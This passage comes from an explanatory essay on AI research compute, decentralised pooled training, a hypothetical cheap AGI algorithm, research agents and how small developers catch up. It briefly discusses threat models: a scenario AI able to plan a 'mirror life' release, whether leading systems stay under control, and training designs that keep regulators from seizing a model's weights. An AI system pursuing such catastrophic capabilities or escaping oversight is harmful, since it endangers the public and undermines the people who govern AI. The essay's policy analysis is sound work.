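The company figures measure spending and include the cost of generating training data, while Ai2's measure chip-hours and exclude data generation. Experiments also tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, so research probably accounts for a smaller share of the calculations than of the spending. But the pattern holds for all of these developers, even though they differ enormously in size. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports the same pattern for Moshi, a speech model whose final runs took between 0.9% and 15.5% of the compute, depending on the component and stage of training.

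Headline training costs are therefore misleading. *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cluster time for its main model at $2.75 million. At the same price of $2 per chip-hour, the whole project comes to about $16.7 million, excluding data generation. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly 3,000 times the Olmo project's total, although that also covers serving customers.

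### How sharing can raise the frontier

If most compute goes on finding out what works, publishing the answers can save other developers much of that compute. Suppose five developers each have 100 units of compute and spend 80 on experiments and 20 on a final run. If each can skip half its experiments because another developer has published the results, it can move 40 units to its final run, making that run three times as large. All five models would improve without anyone inventing anything new, and by the equation that Mertens and colleagues fitted, a score of 50% would rise to about 59%.

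Lambert thinks China's AI industry works somewhat like this. Its leading laboratories publish detailed technical reports, so each can build on ideas the others have already tested. For example, DeepSeek used Moonshot's improvements to Muon. Lambert expects this sharing to keep the laboratories competitive for longer than outsiders assume.

Shared findings can only help a follower so much. If a follower with 100 units of compute needed no experiments, it could use all 100 for its final training run. A leader with 1,000 units that used 20% for its final run would still have a run twice as large. The two runs would be the same size only if the leader used 10%, as OpenAI did in 2024. In practice, every follower has to run some experiments to adapt each method to its own data and hardware.

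The spending figures only weakly support the idea that followers save much by copying. Followers that save this way should be able to devote a larger share of their compute to final training runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's high share also depends on an uncertain estimate for one video model, and without its video models that share falls to about 12%. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive.

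Sometimes a developer benefits just from learning that something is possible. After DeepMind announced its protein-folding model AlphaFold 2, a small academic team built a similar model within seven months from a rough description. Epoch AI estimates that the academic version used about half as much compute, though it was less accurate, scoring 80 to AlphaFold 2's 90 on a standard measure. Other developers likewise built reasoning models after OpenAI announced o1. In both cases outsiders were catching up with an existing advance, so this kind of spread raises the frontier only if the followers then add something new.

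### Who benefits from public findings

Ideas and models move in both directions between open and closed developers. Meta trained Llama 3 with FlashAttention, a university invention. OpenAI used YaRN in its gpt-oss models, and DeepSeek then adopted gpt-oss's change to attention in DeepSeek-V4. American firms accuse Chinese ones of distilling their models, but Hsiao (2026) reported in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers were launching products based on Chinese open models.

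The exchange is uneven because closed laboratories can read everything open groups publish and give back much less. Epoch AI notes that large laboratories still follow the academic literature, and researchers who leave universities for industry take their knowledge with them. Lambert agrees that closed laboratories learn from open work, but thinks they gain less from it because they are some months ahead and have often already tried the same ideas. Companies add to the imbalance when they keep their improvements to open-source tools private.

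Secrecy also wastes compute. Closed laboratories seldom disclose that a method failed at scale, so rivals or outsiders may spend compute finding out the same thing. Nobody knows how much closed laboratories duplicate each other's work, but if they spend 80–90% of their research budgets on things other than final training runs, even a modest overlap would cost billions of dollars.

Publishing a method can raise the frontier and still leave its inventors further behind. With the method from the worked example, a non-profit training at 10²² FLOP would get a tenfold gain, while a closed laboratory training at 10²⁵ FLOP would get a 40-fold gain. The laboratory's advantage would grow from 1,000-fold before publication to 4,000-fold afterwards, measured by the compute the old method would need to match each result. A method that helped equally at every scale would leave the ratio at 1,000, and only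 one that helped small runs more would reduce it.

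## Could a decentralised group be the first to build AGI?

An open community that publishes its best methods can fall further behind the companies that adopt them. A decentralised group, meaning one whose members and computers have no single owner, would have to overcome that handicap to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled people at nearly all intellectual work. People who say that such a group could "get to AGI" may mean any of three events:

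- **Building AGI first.** The group has a working system before any company or government does, including those that keep their systems secret.
- **Building it independently later.** A company gets there first, and the group then trains its own system.
- **Modifying a released AGI.** A company publishes the weights of an AGI-level model, or someone leaks them, and the group adapts the file.

Modifying released weights would be by far the easiest route, because changing a finished model costs much less than training one. But it would depend entirely on another organisation's decision or mistake. Because nobody can recall published weights, anyone who wanted to prevent this would have to persuade the few developers able to publish such a model not to release it.

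Building AGI first is much harder. A group without a giant data centre could try to pool many smaller computers, find an algorithm that needs far less computing, or have AI agents do the research.

### Pooling computers over the internet

In ordinary training across many machines, each machine holds a copy of the model and processes part of every batch of text. The machines then exchange their results before updating their weights. This exchange is very fast inside a data centre but impractically slow over the internet. A model with 10 billion weights, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 20 GB. Sending that much at 100 Mbit/s takes about 27 minutes, and training requires many thousands of these exchanges. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3 this way, at a typical home upload speed of 60 Mbit/s, would take about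 5,000 years.

*DiLoCo* (2023), short for "distributed low-communication", introduced a method that makes the exchanges much rarer:

1. Every machine starts with the same copy of the weights.
2. Each one trains alone on its own text for a fixed number of steps.
3. Each one calculates how far its weights have moved from the shared copy.
4. The machines average these movements and use the result to update the shared copy, with some momentum from earlier rounds. Then the next round begins.

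Suppose one weight starts at 1.00 and two machines move it to 0.90 and 0.96. The average change is −0.07, so without momentum the new shared value is 0.93. If the machines exchanged updates only once, the result would be a model soup, the simple averaging used in merging. DiLoCo repeats the averaging many times, and all machines start each round from the same weights.

Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, shows how much this helps. Each machine needed about 38 minutes for 100 steps, or 23 seconds a step. With the 27-minute transfer from the example above, the chips would be busy for this share of the time:

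- **Exchange after every step:** 23 seconds / (23 seconds + 27 minutes) = 1.4%
- **Exchange after every 100 steps:** 38 minutes / (38 + 27 minutes) = 58%

INTELLECT-1 also compressed what it sent to 8 bits per weight, and its chips were busy about 82% of the time.

The original researchers let machines work alone for up to 500 steps with only a small loss of quality, but the loss grows with the number of machines. Using results from *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), Epoch AI estimates that going from one machine to eight lowers quality as much as dividing the training compute by 1.5. If the trend continued, a network of 10,000 machines would need six times as many FLOP as a data centre to train an equally good model.

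Another approach is to split the model itself, so that each computer holds only a few layers and passes its results to the next. This suits home computers, whose chips have too little memory for a whole large model. The amount of data to send also shrinks relative to the amount of calculation as models grow, because doubling a model's width doubles the data but quadruples the calculations. The company Pluralis has trained a model with 7.5 billion weights this way through a volunteer network.

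### How large pooled runs have become

The largest well-documented pooled run is Covenant-72B (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026), which used much more aggressive compression. From every block of 4,096 numbers, a machine sends only the 64 largest, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. This takes 896 bits instead of 131,072, a 146-fold reduction. The machine adds whatever it left out to its next message, so small changes are delayed rather than lost. The machines alternated between 20 minutes of computing and about 70 seconds of communicating, so they were computing 94.5% of the time.

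The table compares pooled runs with other models. The FLOP figures for Consilience, Covenant-72B and Llama 2 come from the usual rule of six operations per weight for each fragment of text. The general-knowledge scores are from MMLU, where guessing earns about 25%. Lidin and colleagues ran all the tests.

| Model | Computers | Weights | Training FLOP | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, Prime Intellect | Pooled, approved participants | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | 32.7 |
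| Consilience, Nous Research | Pooled, approved participants | 40 billion | 2.9 × 10²³ | 24.2 |
| Covenant-72B, Covenant AI | Pooled, open to anyone | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | 67.1 |
| Llama 2 70B, Meta | Company data centre | 70 billion | 8.4 × 10²³ | 65.6 |
| Marin 535B | Donated cluster | 535 billion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | – |
| Grok 4, xAI | Company data centre | Undisclosed | 5 × 10²⁶ | – |

Covenant-72B did slightly better than Llama 2 70B on this test with little more than half the compute, though it did worse on several others. Pooled training therefore works, but Llama 2 came out in July 2023, more than two years before Covenant-72B, and frontier models had improved since then. Covenant's developers also had newer training data to choose from.

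Although Covenant-72B was open to anyone, each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200 chips, which very few hobbyists own. On average, 17 participants contributed at a time, using about 135 chips in total, and at least 70 took part over the whole run. People have used home computers for smaller training runs. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a 2021 volunteer project that finished a run in 22 days on consumer hardware. The same run would have taken a standard eight-chip server over three months.

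Scaling up with ordinary participants is difficult partly because their machines are unreliable. *Agora* (2026), which proposes a system for pooling the chips of universities and individuals, points out that machines in such a network may leave every few minutes. Conventional training would keep restarting from its last saved copy and make little progress. Participants may also be dishonest. Covenant's software ran quick checks on every participant and tested a sample of the contributions to see whether they reduced the model's error. It combined these results with a running ranking of participants to decide whose contributions to accept, and scaled down unusually large contributions so that nobody could dominate an update.

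Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines because most of the work is generating and checking answers, which needs little communication. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had more than 800 machines generate answers for a model with 32 billion weights. But the model started from QwQ-32B, whose pretraining Alibaba had already paid for.

### Could pooled training catch up?

Epoch AI found that the largest pooled runs of 2025 used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models. But the compute used in pooled runs had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, while that of frontier runs had grown about fivefold. If both trends continued, pooled training would catch up around the middle of 2031.

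Epoch AI doubts that the growth will last that long, because somebody has to own all the computers. It considers two large networks that people have actually assembled:

- **Folding@home**, a volunteer project that simulates proteins, reached 2.43 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at its peak. In 100 days that would come to about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to the training of GPT-4.
- **Bitcoin's** mining equipment is worth about $30 billion. The same money spent on AI hardware could support a run of about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

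A network the size of Bitcoin's would have been large enough for a frontier run in 2025. But at fivefold annual growth from Grok 4, released in July 2025, the largest run would have reached about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. Epoch AI concluded that pooled training at frontier scale was technically feasible but unlikely this decade. Covenant-72B, published three months later, was still within the range of sizes Epoch AI had reported.

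A decentralised group would need to match more than one training run, because developers spend most of their compute on experiments. A single Microsoft site in Atlanta could complete about 70 GPT-4-sized training runs in the 90 to 100 days that the original took, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025). Folding@home at its peak could have completed about one in the same time.

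Leading companies can use the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* argues that companies could link data centres in different regions into one cluster when no single site has enough electricity. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports that Microsoft has signed deals worth more than $10 billion to connect its data centres with fibre. Better methods for training over long distances therefore don't necessarily narrow the gap, since companies can use them over much faster connections than decentralised groups have.

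Donated computing can support a larger training run than pooled computing. The non-profit Marin project launched its largest run in August 2026 with computing donated by the foundation of Jensen and Lori Huang, according to Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026). Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) reports that the run uses 11 Nvidia systems with 72 chips each and about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is more than five times Covenant-72B's total. The team has ten full-time staff, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). They publicly predicted the model's performance before training it, and an earlier run came within 1% of such a prediction. Accurate predictions save a small team a lot of trial and error. Pretraining was due to finish on 1 December. The run is still nearly 200 times smaller than Grok 4's, and it depended on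 one donor.

Pooled training matters more for regulation than for the race to be first. Many proposals for controlling AI assume that officials can find frontier training by looking for enormous data centres. If pooled runs grew large enough, officials would also have to watch thousands of smaller sites, or get help from the companies that sell and rent out the chips. This would be manageable today, because few people own suitable servers and a handful of organisations coordinate the runs. Under the design in *Unextractable Protocol Models*, no participant ever holds the complete weights, so officials couldn't stop the model by seizing one copy. The same design would prevent any participant from secretly taking the model and modifying it.

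### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

All of this assumes that AGI will need enormous amounts of compute. Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the safety of brain-like AI, thinks it won't. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he defends the old idea that a small team could build superintelligence as a "brain in a box in a basement".

Byrnes's main evidence is the cortex, the folded outer part of the human brain. He regards it as a single algorithm, much the same throughout, that learns from scratch. The plan for the whole brain fits in the human genome, and evolution had little time to change it after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans used this one design to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that there is a fairly simple method for general intelligence and that nobody has worked it out.

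He thinks language models use the wrong method. They become capable quickly by imitating human text, but he doesn't expect them ever to found and grow a billion-dollar company without help. A brain-like system would have to learn from scratch, as DeepMind's AlphaZero learned board games by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that took little more.

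Byrnes makes three estimates from this:

- Training a human-level system would need about one gaming graphics chip, and perhaps a couple of weeks.
- Once the new method did anything impressive, 0 to 30 person-years of further research would turn it into superintelligence. The scenario *AI 2027*, which assumes that language models lead to AGI, has millions of person-years of work for the same stretch.
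- Tens of thousands of groups around the world would be able to do the training.

If Byrnes is right, an open community could be first. The cortex is good evidence that some such algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence of how much computing power it would need. The estimate of one gaming chip depends on which brain activities Byrnes counts as useful computation, and nobody can test the estimate until someone builds the system. A commenter on the Alignment Forum copy of *Foom & Doom 1* objected that an algorithm with a simple core could still take a long time to develop.

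An obvious objection is that someone would have found the new method already, given how much money was at stake. Byrnes answered that the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, had also remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. An AI-assisted proof followed in November 2026, which supports his point that long failure doesn't prove a problem has no solution. But the proof also weakens his claim that language models would remain ordinary research tools, like a search engine, and would not discover the new method themselves. If they can discover it, the companies with the best models and the most chips have the best chance of finding it.

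The history of AI methods gives Byrnes mixed support. Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the measured efficiency gains to methods that help most at large scale, which suggests that breakthroughs are linked to large-scale computing. Byrnes replied in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that this pattern comes from language models' dependence on data and compute, so it wouldn't apply to a brain-like system. He is right that experiments on transformers can't measure an algorithm nobody has invented. The transformer fits both views, since discovering it took little compute but it became powerful only with much larger training runs.

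Timing is also uncertain. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Foom & Doom 1* saw no reason to expect a new method within five or ten years, since neuroscientists have long studied the brain without finding one. Another replied that computing has only recently become cheap enough for small groups to do substantial training runs. Byrnes himself guessed 5 to 25 years.

Even an AGI algorithm that needed very little compute would not particularly favour open groups. Byrnes expects much of the progress to come from researchers who test small models and publish their results, which large companies also read. If a public paper came close to a working method, a company could assign hundreds of researchers and AI agents to finish it. An open group would have its best chance of being first if companies ignored the idea until the last step. That is possible because Byrnes expects the method to look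 unimpressive until shortly before it works.

Regulators would find this the hardest route to control. Byrnes thinks knowing where the giant data centres are would help only slightly, and he considers it unrealistic to regulate people who experiment with small models. That leaves persuading the researchers, but he worries that campaigns against language models backfire, because scientists working on alternatives can present their work as the safer choice. Forethought, by contrast, concludes that if most improvements have relied on growing compute, limiting research without limiting compute would probably fail. The two views imply watching different people, so a government unsure which is right would have to watch both groups.

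### Letting AI agents do the research

Open communities have fewer researchers than the large laboratories, and AI agents could make up some of the difference. *Rewriting Prime Agent in Rust* (Thomas, Müller and Karten, 2026) describes how more than 2,000 agents running on GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, rewrote Prime Intellect's coding agent in Rust. They took two weeks and used over 200 billion tokens. A volunteer project would struggle to recruit that many programmers at short notice. But the agents could copy an existing program and check their work against it, which a group trying to build the first AGI could not do.

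Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier* comes closer to real research. Agents based on 18 models tried to improve an optimizer in a version of the training contest that produced Muon. The results show how much of the gap between the starting point and the human record each model closed.

| Model | Weights | Share of the gap closed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 81.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Closed | 53.6 |
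| Kimi K3 | Open | 52.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 35.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Open | 12.3 |

Kimi K3 almost matched Opus 5, so open groups already have access to useful research agents. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because Fable 5 worked for 8.7 days and Kimi K3 for 3.6, and DeepSeek's run was still going. The published 24-hour results imply that Fable 5 had closed about 41% of the gap and Kimi K3 about 24%. None of the models reached the human record.

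For automated research to put an open group ahead, its agents would have to improve AI faster than a laboratory's agents could. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* sets out when such progress would begin to sustain itself. Better algorithms affect the search for further improvements in two ways. They can make the next ones easier or harder to find, and they make AI systems more capable, which lets those systems do more of the research. The test is:

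direct effect + (effect of algorithms on capability × effect of capability on discovery) > 1

Each effect is the percentage change that follows from a 1% increase in its cause. Suppose the direct effect is 0.5 and the other two are 0.5 and 0.6, which gives a total of 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8. Better algorithms then speed up discovery too little to keep growth from slowing, unless developers add people or chips. If the 0.6 rose to 1.2, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate without more of either.

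The economists estimate that progress would pass this threshold if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the gain at roughly 9% per point since coding agents launched, so the loop isn't yet strong enough, although it has been getting stronger. Both numbers are very uncertain.

The model also shows why more agents might not help a small group much. Research needs both ideas and the chips to test them. If a university's cluster can run ten experiments a day, 2,000 agents can choose those ten more carefully, but most of their proposals will go untested. A large laboratory can test many more, and it can use its best agents before anyone else has access to them.

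If current forecasts are right, open groups have little time to overcome this. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, predicted that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. On that schedule, the first such system would almost certainly come from a large laboratory, years before pooled training could catch up if Epoch AI's trends continue.

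A deliberate slowdown could let a decentralised group build AGI first. If governments stopped the largest laboratories but let everyone else continue, smaller groups with open-weight agents would have more time to catch up. Regulators would then need to monitor the computing power that groups use to run agents as well as to train models. They would also have to persuade companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai not to release the weights of strong research agents, because a release would give every group the equivalent of a research team and could not be reversed.

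### Arriving later

If a company builds AGI first, others may still build it independently later. Researchers at MIT argue that small developers will eventually match the leaders on many tasks, even if the leaders' spending keeps growing exponentially. They call this "meek models inheriting the earth". *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) sets out the conditions under which this would and wouldn't happen.

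Better chips and methods raise every developer's effective compute, the amount of computing adjusted for how efficiently a developer uses it. The leader's effective compute grows faster because it also spends more every year. But each increase in compute lowers the error rate by less than the one before. Once the leader makes hardly any mistakes, it has little left to gain, and a small developer's error rate gets closer to the leader's.

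Suppose shared progress multiplies two developers' effective compute by four every year, and the leader's spending multiplies the leader's compute by another four. The error rate is proportional to compute^−0.1, and the length of task a model can handle is proportional to 1/error. Both developers start with an error of 1.00 and can handle one-hour tasks.

| Years | Error, small developer | Error, leader | Gap in error | Task length, small developer (hours) | Task length, leader (hours) |
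|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 4 | 16 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 0.004 | 0.06 | 16 | 256 |
| 30 | 0.016 | 0.0002 | 0.015 | 64 | 4,096 |

For the same two developers, the gap in error grows for five years and then shrinks towards zero, while the gap in task length keeps widening. Fogelson and colleagues prove that scores on a measure with an upper limit always converge eventually, while scores on a measure without one converge only if they rise extremely slowly with compute. In chess, for example, supercomputers can keep improving against each other, but any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion.

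If AGI means matching skilled people, the standard is fixed, so small developers should reach it eventually, even if the leaders are far beyond it by then. Winning a war or a market, however, depends on having a better system than the opponent.

How long this would take depends on how quickly the compute needed for an existing ability falls. Byrnes lists estimates of about three- or fourfold a year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looked specifically at how much less compute later models need to match earlier leaders. It found a 60-fold reduction per year and forecast about 20-fold for the following year, with an 80% range from 2 to 200. A commenter on the LessWrong copy objected that the high figure was due to a few unusually inefficient models, such as Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3.

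If the first AGI takes 10²⁸ FLOP and a non-profit can afford 2.7 × 10²⁴, as Marin can today, the price of compute would have to fall about 3,700-fold for the non-profit to build it on the same budget.

- **At threefold a year:** 7.5 years
- **At 20-fold a year:** 2.7 years
- **At 60-fold a year:** 2.0 years

The faster rates probably owe something to distillation, so a group that refused to learn from the first AGI's outputs would take longer.

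The argument also depends on everyone sharing in the progress. If leading companies kept their best methods secret, small developers would improve more slowly, though they would still catch up eventually as long as shared progress didn't stop altogether. Methods that work better at larger scale would also delay them, because the leaders would gain more from each improvement. The theory doesn't cover the early years, when the gap may widen a lot.

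Those years were the subject of a dispute over *AI 2027*, which hardly mentions open models. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models...* pointed out an apparent contradiction. In the scenario, by February 2028 a system can plan the release of "mirror life", artificial organisms that could destroy the biosphere. If open models were a year behind, anyone could have that ability by February 2029, yet the scenario doesn't discuss this. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's writers, replied that a year's lag "means irrelevance" during an intelligence explosion. He thought that by then superintelligent systems working for governments would detect most attacks and limit the damage from the rest.

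Kokotajlo's reply works only if progress becomes extremely fast and the leading systems stay under control and defend everyone. The first condition is plausible. If AI made research ten times faster, a four-month lag would equal 40 months of progress at today's pace. But a weapon doesn't have to be the most advanced to kill people, so an AGI built too late to affect the race could still be dangerous. Kokotajlo said he wasn't confident about his reply.

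A commenter on the same post raised a more immediate problem. Governments could probably find and stop a training run costing billions of dollars, but adding reasoning to an existing small model had cost about $4,500. If one paper showed how to turn an ordinary open-weight model into a weak AGI, thousands of people could try it at once. This would combine a late discovery with modified weights, and a country that had restricted only new pretraining runs could not stop it.

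If decentralised groups are likely to reach AGI later, controls on chips could delay them further. Fogelson and colleagues argue that such controls can delay restricted developers from reaching a fixed capability threshold but can't prevent it, provided those developers still make some progress. Governments would have to use the delay to prepare for a world with many AGI developers, for example by screening orders for dangerous biological material and fixing software vulnerabilities. A safety agreement would also need the support of more people every year. Today an agreement among a few companies could cover most frontier training, but once many small groups could train an AGI, one that refused to sign might be enough to cause a disaster.
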